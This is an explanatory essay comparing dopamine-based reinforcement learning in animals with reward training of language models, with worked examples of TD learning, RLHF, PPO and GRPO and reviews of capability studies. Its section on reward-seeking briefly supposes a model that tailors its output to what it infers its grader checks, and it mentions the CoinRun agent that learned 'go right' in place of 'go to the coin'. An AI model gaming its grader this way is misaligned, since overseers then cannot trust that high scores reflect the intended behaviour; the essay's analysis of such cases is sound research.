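# Reinforcement learning in human goal-directed behaviour and in reward-trained language models: what the comparison supports

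## Reinforcement learning, dopamine and language-model training

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries an action, receives a number that measures how good the outcome was, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high numbers. Nobody shows it the correct action, unlike in supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer for every example.

In computer science, reinforcement learning is a family of algorithms, some of which grew out of psychologists' theories of animal learning. Neuroscientists use the same algorithms to explain part of how humans and other animals learn from food, money and other outcomes, with the brain chemical dopamine carrying the learning signal. AI developers use related algorithms to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The shared name suggests that people and chatbots learn in the same way, and perhaps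 want things in the same way. Whether they do depends on what "the same way" means, and answering that requires defining a few terms.

### Reward, value and prediction error

*Reward* is the number that measures how good an outcome was and that drives learning. In an animal, its counterpart is some signal in the brain. In everyday speech, and for many neuroscientists, "reward" means an object such as chocolate, but it helps to treat the object as an outcome that produces the number or signal. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, points out that physics and chemistry give limited help in identifying rewarding objects, because no sense organ detects reward as the eye detects light. Researchers recognise these objects by what they make an animal do, such as coming back for more.

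A *reward function* is the rule that turns outcomes into reward. For a chess program, an engineer might write a rule that gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. According to Schultz, evolution has shaped the rule in animals to favour outcomes that help them survive and reproduce. Reward also depends on the animal's condition, since food is more rewarding to a hungry rat than to a full one. Many neural systems assess how good or bad things are, and the single reward number in the theory summarises their joint effect. The brain probably has no single place that holds this number.

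A *policy* is the learned or fixed rule a system uses to choose what to do in a given situation. It can be a simple list of responses or a long calculation, and it often assigns probabilities to several actions.

*Value* is the reward a system can expect from a given situation onwards. A situation that brings no reward itself, such as standing in a bakery queue, can still have a high value because bread usually follows. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying them by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay.

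A *reward prediction error* is the reward received minus the reward predicted. It is positive when things turn out better than expected, negative when they turn out worse, and zero when the prediction was right. This is simple enough when the outcome follows at once, but a chess move can decide a game forty moves later. The *temporal-difference error*, or *TD error*, copes with such delays. It is a prediction error that the learner computes at each moment, as reward now plus the new value minus the previous value:

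δ = r + γV(new situation) − V(previous situation)

Here δ (delta) is the TD error, r is the reward that has just arrived and V is value. The learner then corrects the value of the previous situation by a fraction of the error. That fraction is the learning rate, α (alpha):

V(previous situation) ← V(previous situation) + α × δ

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that if value suddenly rises, and the rise was predictable, the earlier situations should have been valued more highly. A learner can therefore use changes in its own predictions to improve its estimates before any reward arrives.

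Suppose a cue, such as a tone, sounds at unpredictable times, and a drop of juice with a reward of 1 always follows it. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and all values start at zero. The value before the cue stays at zero because the cue comes without warning. The value after the juice is also zero because the trial is over.

On the first trial the cue has no value yet, so the error at the cue is 0. The juice is completely unexpected, so the error there is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of that error is added to the value of the cue, which becomes 0.5. On the second trial the unexpected cue raises the value from 0 to 0.5, so the error at the cue is 0.5. The juice is now half expected, so its error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Half of that error is again added to the value of the cue, so on the third trial the error is 0.75 at the cue and 0.25 at the juice.

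| Trial | Value of the cue before the trial | Error at the cue | Error at the reward | Value of the cue after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

If the experimenter withholds the juice on the third trial, the error when the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and the value of the cue falls to 0.375. If the experimenter keeps giving the juice, the error at the reward shrinks towards 0 and the error at the cue grows towards 1. The error moves from the reward to the earliest reliable sign of it, while the reward stays at 1.

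### From predictions to actions

The animal's actions in this example don't affect the juice. Psychologists call such learning Pavlovian, after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at a sound that regularly preceded food. In operant learning, the outcome depends on an action, as when a cat presses a lever and gets food. An operant learner has to improve its policy as well as its predictions.

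The *actor-critic* scheme does both with a single error. A critic stores values, and an actor stores the policy. The actor selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new situation. The critic then computes the TD error. A positive error raises the critic's estimate for the previous situation and makes the action just taken more likely. A negative error does the opposite.

For example, a rat might be in a box whose current value is 0.5. It presses a lever, receives a reward of 1 and the trial ends, so the error is 0.5. Pressing becomes more likely and the value of the box rises. Once the rat presses almost every time and the value of the box is close to 1, the error is close to zero and the reward hardly changes the policy. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* presents actor-critic learning as one candidate for the brain's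 algorithm, and treats the algorithm's precise form as a major open question.

Reinforcement learning systems also differ in how they choose actions. A *model-free* system uses stored values built up from past reward, while a *model-based* system works out what each action will lead to. The "model" here is knowledge of the environment, not a language model.

A rat in a maze with two turns illustrates the difference between model-free and model-based learning. Turning left at the entrance leads to a fork with boxes worth 0 and 4, and turning right leads to a fork with boxes worth 2 and 3. After enough practice, a model-free rat has stored a value of 4 for turning left at the entrance and 3 for turning right, so it turns left. An experimenter then puts the rat directly into the box that had been worth 4, where it finds food worth only 1. A model-based rat can combine this discovery with its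 knowledge of the maze and turn right next time, towards the box worth 3. A model-free rat still has a value of 4 stored for the left turn, so it goes left again and must run the route, possibly many times, before that value falls below 3.

Looking up a stored value is quick, while working through a model takes more computation but adapts faster. A single system can do both.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between goal-directed actions and habits. A *goal-directed action* depends both on knowing what the action leads to and on currently wanting that outcome. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers, whatever the present value of its outcome. Psychologists distinguish the two with tests such as *outcome devaluation*, in which they make an outcome less wanted and then check whether the action that used to earn it declines. Many researchers explain goal-directed action by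 model-based control and habit by model-free control, although the first two terms are defined by how behaviour responds to change and the other two by the computation involved. Computer scientists often use "goal-directed" more loosely for any system that learns to maximise reward, which includes the model-free rat.

### Dopamine neurons and their targets

The dopamine neurons most important for reward learning lie in two midbrain clusters, the substantia nigra pars compacta and the ventral tegmental area. Their fibres branch so widely that a single neuron in a rat makes roughly 500,000 contacts with other cells. Many of these contacts are in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that receives signals from nearly all of the cortex. Its dorsal (upper) part helps select actions, and its ventral (lower) part helps assign value to what the animal perceives. Other dopamine fibres run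 to the frontal cortex, which includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Gadye (2021), in *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error*, describes the prefrontal cortex as the area for higher-level decisions about actions. Learning in these circuits consists largely of changes in the strength of synapses, the contacts between neurons, and dopamine influences those changes. One proposal puts the critic in the ventral striatum and the actor in the dorsal striatum, with dopamine delivering the TD error to both. The proposal builds on Schultz's recordings from monkeys. Gadye recounts that the mathematician Peter Dayan recognised the prediction error of reinforcement learning theory in these recordings.

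### The stages of language-model training

A language model is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected information-processing units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. The *weights* are the strengths of the connections. Training adjusts them, and they otherwise stay the same from one input to the next. The *activations* are the numbers that the units take on while the network processes a particular input. The nearest counterparts in a brain are the strength of synapses for weights and the momentary firing of neurons for activations.

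According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training starts from random weights, and its first stage is *pretraining* on very large collections of text. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a strong base model asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly begins with George W. Bush, but then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

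*Supervised fine-tuning* trains this text predictor to respond to requests by showing it instructions paired with good responses. The training objective is still next-token prediction, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes, and only the examples are different. Up to this point the model has learned by imitation, with no reward for its own outputs.

Developers usually introduce reward through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the situation, and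 the next token is the action. The reward model serves as the reward function and approximates what people like. Some developers use a shortcut, direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights directly from the human comparisons, without a reward model or, strictly speaking, reinforcement learning.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, an automatic check supplies the reward. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, give unit tests for computer code and verification of mathematical proofs as examples. The model produces an attempt, the check passes or fails it, and training makes successful attempts more probable. Developers do not always use the same sequence of training stages. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), work on reasoning and on agents often skips preference tuning and applies verifiable rewards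 directly to an instruction-following model. The same book stresses that reinforcement learning can reinforce only attempts that a model already makes.

In both RLHF and RLVR, the *grader* is whatever scores the outputs, whether a reward model, a program or a person. The *advantage* of an output is how much better it scored than a baseline, such as the average score of several attempts at the same problem. The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces the output.

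After training, developers deploy the model, normally with fixed weights. A user who corrects a chatbot will often get better answers for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is now part of the text the model processes. This changes the model's activations but not its weights. A new conversation starts without the correction unless the chatbot's software saves it and adds it to the new text. Developers can also collect users' reactions and train the next version on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in commercial systems as a continuing process, in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. A rat pressing a lever has no such division between training and use, because its synapses can change while it acts.

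### Four meanings of "the same kind of reinforcement learning"

Someone who says people and language models undergo the same kind of reinforcement learning may be making any of four claims. One can be true while another is false, so each needs its own evidence.

- **Consequences shape behaviour in both systems.** People and models come to do more of what has turned out well. A researcher can check this by changing the consequences and watching whether behaviour follows. A positive result leaves the mechanism open. An engineer could test a thousand fixed programs, keep the best ten and discard the rest. Consequences would then have shaped the behaviour of the surviving programs, though none of them ever computed a prediction error.

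- **The learning signal is the same.** On this claim, one and the same quantity, such as a TD error, drives the changes in synapses and in weights. The evidence has to come from inside: from recording and stimulating neurons, and from the training algorithms and internal activity of language models. It also has to show that the quantity causes learning, because a signal can resemble a prediction error without teaching the system anything. Even a shared signal would not settle how either system chooses. The model-free rat in the maze learns from TD errors, and it still runs towards a box that has lost most of its worth.

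- **Both systems act for goals in the psychologist's sense.** This concerns the control of behaviour at the time of acting, whatever process of learning produced it. The relevant evidence is what happens when an outcome loses its appeal, or when an action stops leading to it.

- **Both systems pursue reward itself.** A thirsty person who walks to the kitchen acts for the sake of water. It is a further claim that the person acts for the sake of the brain signal that water produces. For language models the corresponding property is *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. "Belief" here need mean no more than information that affects the output. High scores are weak evidence of it. One model may write working code because training strengthened the habit of writing working code, and another because it has worked out that the grader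 runs tests. Both earn the same reward until someone changes what the grader accepts and lets the models know.

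## How reward changes a language model in theory

Reinforcement learning changes a language model through one short procedure, which a training program repeats many times. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, break it into four steps. The program picks a question, has the current model write several answers, works out an advantage for each answer from the grader's score, and then changes the weights:

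new weights = old weights + η × average over the answers of (advantage × gradient)

Here η (eta) is a small number that sets the step size, much like the learning rate α in TD learning. The gradient has one entry for each weight in the network, showing how a small increase in that weight would change the logarithm of the answer's probability. Moving the weights along the gradient makes the answer more probable, and moving them the opposite way makes it less probable.

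Suppose the question is 7 + 5, and the model writes "12" once and "13" once. If "12" has an advantage of 1 and "13" an advantage of −1, the update raises the probability of "12" and lowers that of "13". Doubling the advantages would double the step, and setting them to zero would leave the weights unchanged.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same gradient, but on answers that someone else has written, each given full weight. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the examples itself, and the reward determines each example's weight and whether the update makes that example more or less likely.

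### Reward as a multiplier

The grader scores an answer after the model has finished writing it. While writing, the model reads the question and its own text so far, neither of which contains the score. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a policy as taking only the state as its input. But it also follows the usual textbook wording, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action and "receives" a reward, and this wording hides the fact that the reward is not an input to the policy.

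The forum essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* argues from this that reward selects a model's weights, and that it is a mistake to assume the resulting model wants reward. People often explain reinforcement learning with a dog that likes biscuits and learns that sitting brings them. The essay replaces this example with one in which a trainer asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the others. After enough generations the trainer has a dog that sits on command, even though no dog has ever had a biscuit. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on which it builds, proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater".

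One of the essay's examples is the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had produced the same actions in training, so the reward had favoured both equally.

The breeding comparison is inexact in that a breeder chooses among finished dogs, whereas a gradient update changes a single network using detailed information about how each weight affected the answer. The central point still holds, because the model doesn't receive any of that information as input.

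The fact that a model can learn without reading a reward number may not distinguish it from an animal. A brain's learning can also be described without one: signals arrive, the brain produces an action, some synapses change slightly, and the changed brain responds to the next signals. One difference is that a rat's neural activity carries over from one moment to the next, and the rat can remember pressing the lever, while a model starting a new training answer keeps nothing from the previous one except the changed weights.

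The juice a rat tastes is an outcome of its action, and some language models also observe the outcomes of their actions during training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act over many turns, for example by running code. After each action the agent reads an observation, and a verifier scores the whole sequence at the end. Such a model can read that two tests failed without reading any reward.

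Reward usually stays outside a model's input, but there are exceptions. Decision transformers take a reward figure as part of their input, and any developer can write a score into a prompt. A model may also have learned facts about graders from its training text. Behavioural tests are needed to find out whether it acts on them, because the update rule alone does not settle this.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

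When developers fit the reward model for RLHF, they usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Equal rewards give A a 50% chance, and a reward 1 point higher than B's gives it a 73% chance. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these chances. The formula is older than language models, and researchers have used it for judgements of perceptual stimuli and choices between means of urban transport. Its use in RLHF therefore reflects a shared way of describing choices and is little evidence of how a brain or a network makes them.

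Because the reward model is only an approximation, a language model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. The number β (beta) sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

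The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

best probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this distribution by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained model and the distribution above. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model matches this distribution exactly.

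Suppose a question has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The first has a reward of 0, the second has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The numerators are 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9 and 0.1 × exp(2) ≈ 0.739, which add up to 1.639. Dividing by this sum gives new probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The better answer is now more than four times as probable as before, but the worse one is still more likely.

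| Model | Probability of the better answer | Expected reward | β × divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Best model under the objective | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Model that always gives the better answer | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

Always giving the better answer would score worse than no training, because it would move the model so far from its starting probabilities. With β at 0.1, the optimal model would give the better answer more than 99.9% of the time, and with β at 5, only about 12% of the time. An answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

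Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because there are too many possible answers to sum over. Developers instead move towards the optimum by sampling answers and updating the weights, and they may stop well short of it. Work on reasoning often drops the penalty, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does to encourage exploration.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains two networks, the language model (the actor) and a critic that predicts the remaining reward from the text so far. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes *generalized advantage estimation*, the usual way of turning these predictions into advantages. This method adds up the TD errors from a given token onwards, with less weight on the later ones.

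Suppose a model is solving an equation and the critic's value estimate is 0.4. The model writes a line that factorises the equation correctly, and the estimate rises to 0.7. There is no reward yet, so without discounting the TD error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which pushes the update towards making that line more likely. If the estimate has reached 0.9 by the last token and the answer then receives a reward of 1, the final error is only 0.1.

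PPO also limits how far one round of training can move the model. It divides a token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and multiplies the advantage by that ratio. Once the ratio leaves a band around 1, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the objective. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage from 0.10 to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, updates would be excessively large without this limit.

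The critic is expensive. Liu and colleagues note that it adds memory and computation, and that its inaccurate estimates can make training unstable on long answers. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, removes it. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, the baseline is the average score of several answers to the same question. The advantage is then

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

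If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The rarer result in a group always gets the advantage of larger magnitude, so if three answers were right and one wrong, each right answer would have about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73.

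Every token of a response gets the same advantage. If a response contains nine sound steps and one subtraction error that makes its final answer wrong, the update makes all ten steps less likely. An update also reinforces any pointless detour in a response with a right answer. These effects can average out over many responses, because mistakes are more common in responses with wrong answers. But the score depends only on the final answer, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such rewards alone do not ensure that the final answer depends on the reasoning written before it.

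When all the scores in a group are equal, they provide no training signal for GRPO. If all four answers fail, the average is 0, so every score minus the average is 0, and so is every advantage. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The advantages are also 0 when all four answers are correct. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this affects the hardest problems most. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 92% of groups of eight answers will contain no success and so provide no signal. The model can still improve on the problem indirectly, since updates from other problems change the same weights.

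### Comparison with temporal-difference learning

The juice example and GRPO both subtract an expectation from a reward. What counts as an expectation differs a good deal.

| | TD learning with actor and critic | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the expectation | Stored values, learned from past reward | Critic network, learned from past scores | Average score of the current group |
| When errors arise | At each moment | At each token | Once per answer, after scoring |
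| What the errors change | Values and policy | Critic and policy | Policy only |
| Effect of a fully expected reward | None | None | None, if the whole group scores the same |
| When learning takes place | Can be during behaviour | Between batches of answers | Between batches of answers |

GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group, so earlier results on a problem don't affect the baseline. A model might fail a problem for weeks, until updates on other problems give it the missing skill and it gets all four answers right. A TD learner with a stored value near zero would have an error of nearly 1 for each answer. Under GRPO, all four scores equal the baseline, so the answers produce no update.

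GRPO also has nothing that corresponds to the error at the tone, because it makes no predictions before the final score. A good first line and a fatal typing error in the last line both affect learning only through that score.

PPO is much closer to the actor-critic scheme that some neuroscientists propose for the striatum, since it has a learned value, a TD error at each token and a separate policy. The likeness applies to training, because developers normally stop using the critic afterwards. The critic learns directly from the scores, and when it shares weights with the actor, learning to predict reward also changes the network that writes the answers.

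Whether brains and language models share a learning signal depends on the algorithm used to train the model, so a developer's use of "reinforcement learning" is not enough to establish that they do.

### Raising the probability of a correct answer

Davis and Recht show that several algorithms do nearly the same thing when answers are scored as right or wrong. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Each algorithm increases the average, over the questions, of some function that always rises with p.

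REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the score itself as the advantage in its simplest form and increases p. In rejection sampling the developer throws away the wrong answers and fine-tunes on the correct ones, which approximately increases log p. GRPO approximately increases 2 arcsin √p. The slope of each function shows how much emphasis a question gets, relative to plain REINFORCE:

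| Probability of a correct answer | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO (idealised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | about 1 | about 10 |

Rejection sampling therefore favours hard questions, and GRPO favours questions that are either very hard or nearly mastered. With a single question, the choice of function does not change the goal. With many questions, a sufficiently flexible model that reached the optimum would answer all of them correctly under any of the functions. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the functions to plain p, though the choice may affect how training proceeds.

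On this view, much of the machinery simply makes success more frequent, which is close to the everyday sense of learning from consequences. This is why, as Davis and Recht stress, the base model must already succeed sometimes. If neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, refining the algorithm will not help. Their analysis leaves out graded scores and learned critics, but PPO with a learned critic cannot reinforce a solution that nobody has written either.

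### New abilities or a reweighting of old ones

A language model gives nearly every string of text some probability, however small. In that sense a base model can already produce any solution, so researchers need a stricter test of whether training has added something. Most use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should solve more problems when each model gets one attempt, and the base model should catch up when each gets hundreds.

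Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model overtook its RLVR-trained version and led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

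Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 of these in one benchmark, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, performed similarly, as one would expect from Davis and Recht's analysis. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did expand the set of solvable problems.

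Reweighting through reinforcement learning can do more than make a model favour its likeliest outputs more strongly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 problems from a US mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%, but making the base model favour its own likeliest outputs more strongly brought no gain on these problems. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the success rate to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain.

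Some of the borrowed choices look trivial. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. But using a fixed rule to insert "Wait", another word the trained model often uses, cut the success rate to 4.5%. Much of the benefit evidently comes from making the right choice at the right point. At 256 attempts, the base and trained models were about equal, at 61.6% and 61.4%, while the hybrid solved 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues say that this does not establish whether training creates reasoning paths that the base model lacks.

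The argument that reward can give a model new abilities rests largely on how existing skills combine. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Getting better at steps it could already sometimes do therefore lets the model solve a problem it almost never solved before.

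To test this, they trained models only on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Multiplying the success rates for the single steps predicted success on the longer problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximises the average reward, which can rise even when performance on a minority of problems falls.

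The disagreement with Yue and colleagues is partly about what counts as an "ability". Wang and colleagues class a problem as beyond a model when the model's success rate on it is below about 2.3%. A base model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. A researcher who allows 1,024 attempts would probably conclude that the base model already had the ability.

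Other experiments ask whether trained skills combine in ways that the training did not include:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained by reinforcement learning went on to solve puzzles with more numbers, and solutions with structures absent from training.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) reports training on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters then scored 69.4%, against 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning.
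- In *OMEGA* (2025), training greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new kind of strategy.

Reinforcement learning can thus extend known skills to longer or differently arranged problems, and the evidence that it produces new strategies is weaker.

The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to determine for agents that use tools, because each result can make a new next step possible. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of searching. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, reinforcement learning raised the number solved from 77 to 81. On 100 mathematics problems the number stayed at 84, but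 the training had included no mathematics, so this result is weak evidence about RLVR for mathematics.

The gain from 77 to 81 came from five newly solved problems and one that was no longer solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The difference from supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems is less likely to be due to chance, since the reinforcement-trained model solved nine problems that the fine-tuned model could not, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the reinforcement-trained model could not.

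Zhu and colleagues found a wider gap on interactive tasks, with trained agents ahead of their base models at every number of attempts. But the trained agent's individual actions were no better on average than the base model's. Given the same situation, it chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases on a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Much of the trained agent's advantage came from recovering from errors, and it shrank or reversed when the agent had few turns.

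The base model also assigned the trained agent's individual actions nearly as high a probability as its own, but the trained model assigned whole successful sequences a far higher probability than the base model did. Both descriptions are partly right, because a sequence of likely steps can itself be unlikely. A low probability does not prove that the base model could never succeed, since any exact sequence is improbable and another might work just as well.

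Cai and colleagues tried to solve the problem of groups in which every answer fails. They had a stronger teacher write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, fine-tuned the model on those solutions and then applied GRPO, repeating this for three rounds. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In these experiments, the models needed a few solutions from a teacher before the reward could reinforce anything new.

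## What dopamine neurons signal and cause in animals

Two kinds of experiment test the idea that dopamine carries a reward prediction error. In one, researchers record dopamine neurons while an animal learns and compare the activity with the errors an algorithm would compute. A close match shows only a correlation. In the other, researchers switch the neurons on or off and check whether the animal later behaves differently. This can show that dopamine causes learning, but artificial stimulation may differ from the neurons' natural activity, so it reveals less about what they normally signal.

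### Recordings from monkeys

The best-known recordings come from macaques that received drops of juice, often after a cue. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the activity of single dopamine neurons with the TD error. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons behaved as the theory predicts, with three patterns:

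- An unexpected reward, or a cue that predicted one, made the neurons fire more.
- A fully expected reward left their firing unchanged.
- When an expected reward failed to arrive, they fired less.

The juice example gives the same pattern once learning is complete, with errors of 1 at the cue, 0 when the juice arrives and −1 if it doesn't.

The second pattern rules out the simplest alternative, that the neurons respond to reward itself, since the juice is the same whether or not the monkey expects it. The third pattern is even harder to explain without a prediction, because nothing reaches the monkey's senses when the juice fails to arrive. The drop in firing must therefore depend on an expectation of the juice and its timing.

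Other groups have since found the same patterns in several species and with several recording methods. Dudhabhate and Costa add that many dopamine neurons do not follow the prediction error at all. The match is best in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, especially to a part of it called the nucleus accumbens. They also say the match is best in tasks that a simple TD learner can solve. Most of the disagreements described below arose in other tasks.

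### Switching dopamine neurons on and off

Most recent causal tests use *optogenetics*, in which researchers give selected neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then control them with light from an implanted optical fibre. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, used light to imitate the burst of dopamine-neuron firing, about 200 milliseconds long, that follows an unexpectedly good outcome. The light-induced bursts were enough to reinforce an action in mice.

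That result alone would fit a reward signal as well as an error signal. An older effect called *blocking* helps distinguish the two. If a rat has learned that food follows a tone, and a light is then switched on together with the tone, the rat learns little about the light, even though the usual food follows every time. In TD terms, the tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to give the light a value. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the new cue because the stimulation supplied the missing error. In other experiments, briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons had the effects of a negative error.

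Stimulating dopamine neurons can also change what an animal chooses. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes monkeys that saw two neutral images. Juice followed one image, and juice plus stimulation followed the other. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the image that led to the stimulation, and their dopamine neurons responded to it more strongly.

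It is less clear what an animal learns when dopamine rises. In the TD account, dopamine raises the value of whatever came before it. But a rat could also respond to a light because it has learned that the light leads to food, and it currently wants food. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) tested these two explanations by stimulating dopamine neurons in situations where a natural error would occur. The rats learned which events followed the earlier cues, which is the kind of knowledge a model-based system uses, but the cues did not take on a value of their own.

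### A circuit that computes a temporal difference

For nearly thirty years, researchers had much better evidence that dopamine activity resembles a TD error than explanations of how the brain calculates one. In an October 2025 preprint, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard traced a large part of the calculation to two types of neuron.

A natural reward such as water affects much of the brain, so the group replaced it with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Mice smelled one of two odours. Stimulation followed the first odour on 75% of trials, at a strength that matched the dopamine response to a drop of water, and nothing followed the second. Over days of training, dopamine neurons began to respond to the first odour and responded less to the stimulation when it was expected, and their activity dipped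 when expected stimulation did not come. All three patterns from the monkey recordings had developed without any natural reward.

The training had also changed neurons in the nucleus accumbens that carry the D1 dopamine receptor. These neurons responded increasingly to the odour that predicted stimulation and did not respond to dopamine release itself, as one would expect of a stored value. Neighbouring neurons with the D2 receptor did not change in this way.

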